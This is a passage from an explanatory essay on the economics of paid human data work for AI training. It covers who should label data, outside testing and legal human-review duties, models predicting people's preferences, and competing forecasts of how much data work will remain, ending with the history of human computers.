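Choosing which problems to work on may be another task for people. Chandra and colleagues write that physicists roughly share a sense of which problems are interesting, and that AI systems asked to suggest new ones tend to dwell on details that people find dull. They also found the systems poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is equally interesting. They haven't measured any of this and say other researchers' experience may differ. Physicists also may not be the final standard. If "interesting" means likely to lead to a discovery, a model could learn to judge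 it from the history of physics, and might become better at it than physicists.

### Whose answer counts?

When people's judgments are the standard, a developer has to decide which people to ask, and the usual ways of combining labels can give the wrong result. Suppose 90% of disabled people find a certain joke about wheelchairs insulting, 20% of other people do, and 10% of a crowd platform's workers are disabled. Then 27% of the workers would call the joke insulting. If the developer asks five workers at random and takes the majority answer, the joke has an 87% chance of being labeled "not insulting". Asking more workers at random makes that label more likely. If the developer asks five disabled workers instead, there is a 99% chance that the majority will call the joke insulting.

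The Dawid–Skene method doesn't help, because it gives less weight to workers who often disagree with the rest, as disabled workers would about jokes like this one. Munir and colleagues call this the "noisy sensor" fallacy. It treats a worker like a faulty thermometer when she may be accurately reporting something the others don't experience.

Their review found similar problems with age, gender and culture. Developers who rely on Western raters can miss the importance of honour or religion elsewhere, and AI systems have failed to recognise threats in the slang children use with one another. Workers may also hide their real opinions and give the answer they think the requester wants, because the requester can reject their work.

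Munir and colleagues describe several alternatives to a single "correct" label. Developers can keep every worker's answer and train a model to predict how different people would respond. Developers can also ask workers for their reasons, which help distinguish real disagreement from carelessness. These methods preserve the disagreement, but somebody still has to decide what the chatbot should do about it. If a disabled comedian wants the joke for her own show, her opinion matters more than that of any sample of people. The publisher will be responsible for the joke if it's for a school textbook.

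A company that wants to know what its users like should ask a sample of them, and one that wants its own policy applied should ask whoever is responsible for the policy. Neither has much reason to ask whichever workers are cheapest. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the preferences of about 40 contractors. That was reasonable for judging whether an answer was clear, but 40 people can't represent the public on disputed questions.

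### Testing and legal duties

Developers benefit from good test scores, so customers and governments want outsiders to test models. Those outsiders may not need to hire many people. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, combines nine tests into its main index, and software or other models mark all nine. Sometimes a panel of three models from different developers does the marking, so that no company's style has an advantage.

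People mostly contribute by writing the tests. Programmers who maintain open-source projects helped build one of the nine, and industry experts built another around business projects that last several weeks. People also have to replace questions that become too easy. When a new version of CritPt came out, seven leading models solved 30 of its 70 problems on every attempt, so Artificial Analysis uses only the other 40 in its index.

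These tests may not be independent of the data business. Surge AI made one of the nine, and Scale AI helped to make HLE-Diamond. Both companies sell training data to developers whose models these tests rank. They may have kept the two activities apart, but a government that wanted an independent test would do better to pay the specialists itself. Some audits need no specialists in the subject. New York City requires employers who use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, mainly by comparing how often the software favours applicants of each sex and race.

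Other laws require a person to take part in individual decisions. European data-protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many important decisions that companies make about them entirely by computer. The European Union's AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants, to assign supervisors with the training and authority to overrule the system. For some uses of facial recognition, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These AI Act rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed delaying them until December 2027.

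California's rule for health insurers is more specific. Since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse cover on the grounds that a treatment isn't medically necessary. Suppose an insurer gets a million requests a year and refuses 100,000 of them on those grounds. At ten minutes each, the refusals would take 16,700 hours, a year's work for about eight full-time doctors.

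Even when the law requires a doctor to make a decision, she may give it little attention. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. At 1.2 seconds each, one doctor could refuse 100,000 requests in about 33 hours.

Legal duties of this kind will probably keep some people in work even if models become more accurate than those people, because the law requires somebody who can lose a licence or answer questions in court. But the duties favour employees and licensed professionals, and general crowd workers can't fulfil them. They may also reduce demand for data vendors, because every time a doctor overrules a model, the insurer gets an example of a mistake with an expert's correction. If privacy law allows the insurer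 to train on those examples, it has less reason to buy similar ones from a vendor like Mercor.

### Could models predict what people would say?

If a model could predict people's preferences reliably, a developer wouldn't need to ask them so often. Park and colleagues tested such predictions in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and had the model predict the person's answers to a long-running national survey. It got 69% right. When the same people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated only 81% of their answers, so the model did about 85% as well as they did. When it knew only facts such as a person's age, sex, race and politics, it did about 71% as well.

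These were 2024 models, and newer ones can probably do better. Models can also predict average answers more accurately than individual ones, if their errors aren't all in the same direction. They already tend to disagree with one another about the texts that human labellers disagree about. Models will probably soon supply most of the answers to routine questions about what users like.

The predictions still need checking, especially when opinions change or the question is new. To estimate what share of a group holds an opinion, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, a developer needs a random sample of about 385 people, however large the group is. Covering 20 groups would take 7,700 people. Paying each of them $12 an hour for 15 minutes would cost $23,100, so a monthly survey would cost under $280,000 a year, plus the platform's fees. This work suits a platform such as Prolific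 and could continue for as long as people's opinions keep changing, but the market is very small compared with what specialist vendors sell now.

A model's prediction can't replace people's agreement when a decision needs that agreement to be valid. A model may correctly predict that a tenant would settle for $900 of her deposit, but the landlord has no settlement until she accepts his offer.

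## Does better AI raise or lower the demand for human data?

Some questions will always need a person's answer, but we can't infer from this how much paid work there will be. Vendors expect a lot of it. Foody writes that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. The opposite view is that every improvement lets a model take over more of the work. Both views can be partly right, because AI progress changes several factors that determine how many hours of work developers buy.

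### What determines the hours

The amount of human data work in a year is roughly

(new kinds of task × hours to teach each) + (old kinds of task × share that go out of date × hours to update each)

where a kind of task is something like "resolve a dispute over a tenant's deposit". To see how the parts interact, imagine that developers start teaching 1,000 new kinds of task a year at 2,000 hours each. They have already taught 5,000 kinds, of which 10% need an update each year at 1,000 hours each:

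| Scenario | Teaching new tasks | Updating old ones | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 million | 0.5 million | 2.5 million |
| AI cuts the hours per task by 80% | 0.4 million | 0.1 million | 0.5 million |
| Developers also teach five times as many new kinds | 2 million | 0.1 million | 2.1 million |
| The same, after ten years at that rate | 2 million | 1.1 million | 3.1 million |
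| Developers then run out of new kinds to teach | 0 | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |

In this example, AI that does 80% of the work on each task reduces human work only if developers don't find many more tasks to teach. The work of keeping old kinds of task current also grows, because there are eventually 55,000 of them. But the numbers are invented, and the result depends entirely on them.

Better AI can both reduce and increase the hours of human work each task takes. Models can now draft documents, vary an expert's examples and do much of the checking. But as models improve, developers want longer tasks. Mechanize says an attempt at a problem from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of fixing software bugs, uses about 20,000 tokens, while attempts at newer training tasks average around 100,000. A specialist will usually need more time to write and check the longer tasks, though probably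 not five times as much.

Developers will order more data only if it still improves their models. In January 2026 Mercor reported that training on its experts' data had tripled a model's score on corporate law tasks, and that the nearly linear trend suggested more data would keep helping. But Mercor sells the data, and the trend can't continue forever because scores stop at 100%. Demand for data in some subjects may already have peaked. One person told Barber and Denain that "math might be shrinking" as a source of training tasks.

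### One rubric, ten million tenants

The formula doesn't include the number of people who use a model. A lawyer who writes a rubric about deposits does the same work whether the chatbot later advises ten thousand tenants or ten million, while lawyers who advise tenants in person need twice as many hours for twice as many tenants. Economists call a good like the rubric nonrival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) argues that economists still need to build this property into their models of how companies produce AI.

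Vendors also sell the same data more than once. Mercor offers more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in *Off-the-shelf data*. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, which suggests that vendors expect to sell a typical task about that many times. If a task that took ten hours sells to five developers, each sale pays for two hours of work.

Wider use can still create work indirectly. Testing will probably miss a mistake that affects one conversation in a million, but the mistake will come up about ten times in ten million conversations, and someone may then pay an expert to fix it. More customers also bring in more money to spend on data. But neither effect needs to grow in proportion to use, since a single correction can help every later user.

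### How much work is left to teach?

Foody points out that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each containing work that nobody has tested AI on. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* tries to measure how much work is untested. It uses a government list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks, which a model matched to the questions in 29 tests of AI systems. A task counts as covered if it matches at least five questions. By this standard, the tests cover 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, and 208 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

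A company that sells tests made the map, but academic researchers found a similar imbalance. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 tests of AI agents in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* The questions were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the questions and law for 0.3%, although people in both fields do most of their work on computers. Wang and colleagues think developers have favoured work that is easy to describe and score.

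AI may still be able to do tasks that no test covers. Mercor's tests cover many of lawyers' tasks but barely any of legal secretaries', yet a model that can draft a contract can presumably format one. Mercor also left out tests on which leading models already score well, so some of the apparent gaps are tasks that AI can already do well. It limited the number of tests in each field, and says that its incomplete list biases the coverage figures downwards. Many of the uncovered tasks involve physical work, which a chatbot can't do however much text it learns from.

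The gap also looks much smaller in dollars. There are 17,873 uncovered tasks. At $1,000 per question, near the middle of the usual price range for training tasks, filling the gap would cost:

| Questions per uncovered task | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 5 (Mercor's threshold) | $89 million |
| 100 | $1.8 billion |
| 1,000 | $17.9 billion |

Writing five questions for every task in the American economy that tests don't yet cover would cost about half of what Mercor took in during June 2026. Training a model takes many more questions than testing one, so the lower rows of the table are closer to the possible demand. But a developer wouldn't pay for all of those questions. Mercor found that tests are more likely to cover occupations with a large total wage bill, so the remaining occupations tend to be worth less to automate. One question can also match several tasks, which would reduce the cost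 further.

### Will there always be new tasks?

AI may create work that nobody does today. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model an economy in which firms automate old tasks while inventing new ones that people initially do better. Automation makes labour cheaper, which gives firms more reason to invent tasks for people, so the two processes can stay in balance. But if capital becomes cheap enough compared with wages, firms eventually automate everything.

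How much work people keep depends on how long they stay better than AI at the new tasks. If firms invent 100 new tasks a year and each takes five years to automate, people will be doing 500 of them at any time. If automation takes six months, they will be doing only 50. The amount of data work, by contrast, depends mainly on how many new tasks arrive each year. Even if people do a new task for only a few weeks, somebody gets paid to teach it to a model if the model has to learn it from people.

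Ali Ansari, founder of the data vendor micro1, makes a version of this argument in *Human data will be a $1 trillion/year market* (Ansari, 2026). He describes a permanent loop in which people use the time automation saves to invent new work, which gradually becomes routine enough to automate. His forecast of $1 trillion a year is 125 to 200 times what the main specialist vendors probably sell now. Gray and Suri also expected a new gap to open whenever software closed the last one. The Social Media Collective (2015), a Microsoft research group, had predicted the "rapid creation and destruction of labor markets for new types of tasks".

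These arguments could all be right about new tasks and still be wrong about data work, because a model might learn a new task from recordings of people doing it, from automatic checks or from instructions an employer has already written. The loop supports a data business only if people have to prepare the training material.

### The "No Last Mile" model

Maintaining old data could provide steadier work, because it would continue even if people stopped inventing new tasks. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) argues that this need for maintenance makes human data work permanent. The paper's mathematical model predicts that about 6% of all labour will go to human data work in the long run.

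Three of the paper's four writers work for micro1, a company that benefits from this conclusion. It lists Ali Ansari as its chief executive, Mark Esposito as its chief economist and Ava Fitoussy as a member of its technical staff. The fourth writer, Liu Zhang, is at Harvard. The company's interest is a good reason to look closely at the assumptions, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

In the model, people do either data work or ordinary work. Data workers build up a stock of AI capability, which makes the whole economy more productive. The stock wears away through drift. The long-run share of labour in data work is

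γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| γ | Percentage rise in output from 1% more AI capability | 0.05 |
| δ | Share of capability lost to drift each year | 0.15 |
| α | Share of output that goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings and machines | 0.35 |
| r | Discount rate, the yearly reduction in the value of a future benefit | 0.04 |

The formula comes from comparing what one more worker would add in each kind of work. Y is total output, k is the stock of capability, D is the number of data workers and W is the number of ordinary workers.

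1. One more ordinary worker adds (1 − α)Y/W to output.
2. If each data worker adds *a* units of capability a year, the stock stays constant when the aD units they add equal the δk units that drift removes. So k = aD/δ.
3. One more unit of capability raises output by γY/k at first, and by less each year as it wears away. Counting later years at a discount, it is worth γY/(k(r + δ)) in total.
4. One more data worker adds *a* of these units, worth aγY/(k(r + δ)). Replacing k with aD/δ turns this into γδY/(D(r + δ)).
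5. Workers move to whichever job pays more until the two values are equal. That gives D/W = γδ/((1 − α)(r + δ)), and dividing D by D + W gives the formula.

With the example values, γδ is 0.0075 and (1 − α)(r + δ) is 0.1235, so the share is 0.0075/0.131, or 5.7%.

The quantity *a* cancels out in step 4, so if better tools let each data worker accomplish twice as much, the share stays at 5.7% and the economy ends up with twice as much capability. This result assumes that another 1% of capability raises output by the same percentage no matter how much capability there already is. If that percentage shrank as capability grew, better tools would reduce the share.

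Doubling the drift rate δ to 0.30 raises the share only to 6.4%, because capability that wears out quickly is less worth building. The share is much more sensitive to γ, which nobody has measured. Increasing γ from 0.02 to 0.08, the range the paper uses, raises the share from 2.4% to 8.9%.

The headline figure comes from 200,000 simulations that picked each of the four values at random from a chosen range. They gave an average share of 5.85%, and 80% of the results were between 3.1% and 8.5%. But the simulations add almost no information beyond the ranges, since putting the middle of each range into the formula gives 6.0%.

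A longer version of the model splits capability into families of tasks. Extra hours of human work achieve less on families that AI already handles well, so work moves to newer ones, and pay is highest where few people have the necessary skills. This fits the market in 2026, where vendors pay civil rights lawyers far more than video reviewers, but a market that was going to disappear would show the same pattern.

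### How fast does data lose value?

*No Last Mile* assumes that drift removes 8% to 25% of capability a year, but doesn't measure it. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) provide one of the few measurements in *Time and the Value of Data*. They trained versions of GPT-2, a small early language model, on Reddit posts from different periods and tested how well each predicted the next word in recent posts. After seven years, 100 megabytes of text was as useful as 50 megabytes of current text. That equals a steady loss of about 9% a year, and putting 9% into the formula gives a share of 5.1%.

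They also prove that an unlimited amount of outdated data can be worth less than a limited amount of recent data. Autocomplete trained on every letter mailed a century ago would never suggest "iPhone". So a developer can't always make up for drift by keeping more old data.

Drift makes recent data valuable, but developers don't necessarily have to buy it from data workers. Reddit's users write new posts without pay, and when California changes its deposit rules, the state publishes the new law. A developer needs to pay a lawyer only if its model can't use the new law to revise the old rubrics.

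Drift also varies a lot between subjects. A correct proof stays correct, while a task built around last year's tax forms may be useless. Tests can also lose value because models get better at them. Mercor sells an extended version of GDPval, a public test of professional work in 44 occupations. Mercor reports that five leading models score 79% to 86% on the original but 58% to 65% on its version. Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five on the original and the highest on the new version, so the public test may no longer rank these models reliably. But Mercor's questions may just be harder, in which case the lower scores are weak evidence that the original test has lost value.

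### What if machines do the upkeep?

In the model behind *No Last Mile*, output depends on a stock of AI capability that only human labour can add to. If everyone stopped doing data work, the stock would shrink to nothing and output would fall to zero, so any sensible division of labour must include some data work. The paper therefore assumes its main conclusion in its description of how the economy works. Real economies produced plenty before AI existed, and a model that allowed for this could put the share of labour in data work at zero.

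If machines can do the upkeep as well as people for less money, the human share of that work falls to zero, however fast the drift is. Suppose a lawyer charges $150 to update a rubric and a model can do it equally well for $2. The developer will use the model. If the law starts changing twice as often, the developer will spend $4 instead of $2 and still pay the lawyer nothing.

There are many possibilities between these extremes. The following calculation isn't in the paper, but changes only one of its assumptions. Instead of depending on people alone, the capability added each year is proportional to

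(human work)^θ × (machine work)^(1 − θ)

This is known as a Cobb–Douglas form. Both kinds of work are necessary, and θ is the share of upkeep spending that goes to people. One more data worker now adds only θ times as much value as in step 4, so θγ replaces γ in the formula. With the other example values unchanged, the results are:

| θ | Share of labour in data work | Number of US workers |
|---|---|---|
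| 1 (the original model) | 5.7% | 9.2 million |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 4.7 million |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 0.06% | 100,000 |

The paper calls its 6% estimate conservative because it uses low values for γ and δ. But those low values can't make up for leaving out machines, since including machines could reduce the share by a factor of ten or a hundred.

Nobody knows the right value of θ, which can differ greatly from the share of items that people handle. A company that has people redo only the 10% of messages its model is least sure of can still spend 96% of its labelling budget on those people. For proofs that Lean checks, people's share of the budget is probably close to zero. The Cobb–Douglas form keeps θ constant as machines get cheaper, but θ will fall if machines can increasingly do the part that people now do.

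### Nine million data workers?

About 160 million people work in the United States, so 5.85% of them would be roughly 9.4 million. Far fewer people now do this work for vendors. In July 2026 Mercor was paying out $4 million a day at an average of more than $95 an hour, which covers at most 42,000 hours a day, or the equivalent of about 7,700 full-time workers. Many of these workers live outside the United States. Many more people do the work part-time, and Sacra estimates that Mercor has hired over 100,000 people in total.

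The main specialist vendors together probably sell $5 billion to $8 billion a year. If two-thirds of the higher figure went to workers, it would pay for 28,000 full-time jobs at $95 an hour, or 178,000 at $15 an hour. Even if all 178,000 workers were American, they would make up only 0.11% of the country's workforce, less than one-fiftieth of the model's share.

Vendors' figures don't disprove the prediction, however, because *No Last Mile* uses a much wider definition of data work. That definition includes auditing, handling exceptions and updating AI systems inside ordinary companies. A bank employee who takes over when a chatbot can't resolve a complaint could count, at least for the time she spends recording what went wrong. Millions of people may do some work like this, but nobody has counted their hours. *No Last Mile* suggests estimating the total from job adverts.

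The wider definition makes the forecast more believable but less useful to investors in data vendors. Most of those 9.4 million people would be employees who maintain their own company's systems. Even if the model's estimate of the amount of work is accurate, micro1 and Mercor may not be the ones selling it.

### When ordinary work supplies the data

*Data-Driven Automation*, by the MIT economists Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), presents a rival model with nearly opposite assumptions. It treats data as a free by-product of work. Every time someone does a task, the economy gains data that makes machines better at it, and that data never loses value. In this model, nobody needs to hire data workers, because people's ordinary work trains the machines that replace them.

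Whether machines take over every task depends on how easily one kind of output can replace another. If the economy needs some of every kind, people have to keep doing the tasks machines are bad at, which produces the data machines lack. If one output can easily replace another, production may concentrate on tasks where machines already have plenty of data, and people may keep some of the rest indefinitely. Even then, machines eventually take over everything if data from each task also helps them with related ones and a chain of such links connects all the tasks.

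Automating the remaining tasks could still take a very long time. With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks that people do eventually shrinks along a power law, so each further reduction takes longer than the last. For example, if the share is inversely proportional to time, it halves between year 10 and year 20, but doesn't halve again until year 40. People keep the last tasks because machines, though able to do them, would cost more. The same could happen in data work, where a company might find it cheaper to ask an employee about an odd invoice than to run a model.

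Farboodi and colleagues' model has no market for paid data, so it can't be used to predict how large that market will be. *No Last Mile* models paid data as the only source, which means it can't show whether the market will survive. Real AI systems learn from both paid data and other sources, and only some of that data drifts. The most useful evidence would be how often developers pay people to redo old tasks when they could use recordings, public documents or another model instead.

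Paid checking may also reduce the need for more of it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls this the codifier's curse. When an expert corrects a model, her correction becomes training data that helps the next model manage without her. The paper compares her position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. If one expert refuses the work, another will take the money and the model will improve anyway. Peter Valdes-Dapena, the journalist who criticises AI-written articles for Mercor, gave much the same reason for continuing.

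Whether the work runs out depends on how fast drift produces new cases. Imagine a model that mishandles 500 kinds of deposit dispute. Lawyers teach it to handle 100 of them a year, while changes in the law and in landlords' behaviour create 30 more. The backlog shrinks by 70 a year and is gone after about seven years. From then on the lawyers have only 30 kinds a year to teach, less than a third of their former work. The work never ends completely, as *No Last Mile* predicts, but most of it was temporary.

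### Human computers

The history of human computers is one test of what happens to skilled mental work when demand for its results keeps growing. "Computer" was a job from the eighteenth century to the middle of the twentieth. Astronomers hired people to calculate the positions of the moon and planets, and governments later hired them for navigation tables, surveys and engineering. The number of computers grew as science did. Logarithm tables and mechanical calculators made each person much faster, and organisations responded by ordering more calculations.

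During the Second World War, the US Army employed nearly 200 women at the University of Pennsylvania to calculate the paths of artillery shells. One path took a person with a desk calculator about 20 hours, and a table for one type of gun needed around 3,000 paths. The Army paid for an electronic computer, ENIAC, to speed this up, and it could calculate a path in 30 seconds. People kept calculating by hand for some years because early machines were scarce, expensive and unreliable. In 1962 the astronaut John Glenn wanted Katherine Johnson, a mathematician at NASA, to check an electronic computer's figures for his orbit before he flew. By the 1970s the job of calculating by hand had almost disappeared.

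Demand for calculation has grown vastly since 1945, but people lost the work because a machine could do the whole calculation. Desk calculators had made people more productive without replacing them, like an increase in *a* in the *No Last Mile* formula. ENIAC replaced them at lower cost, so the work could not return to people however much demand grew.

The comparison has limits. Arithmetic doesn't change over time, and its answers don't depend on anyone's wishes, so it is much more like checking a physics calculation than finding out what tenants want. Electronic computers also created new work. Six of the women from Pennsylvania became ENIAC's first programmers, and programming later employed far more people than hand calculation ever had.
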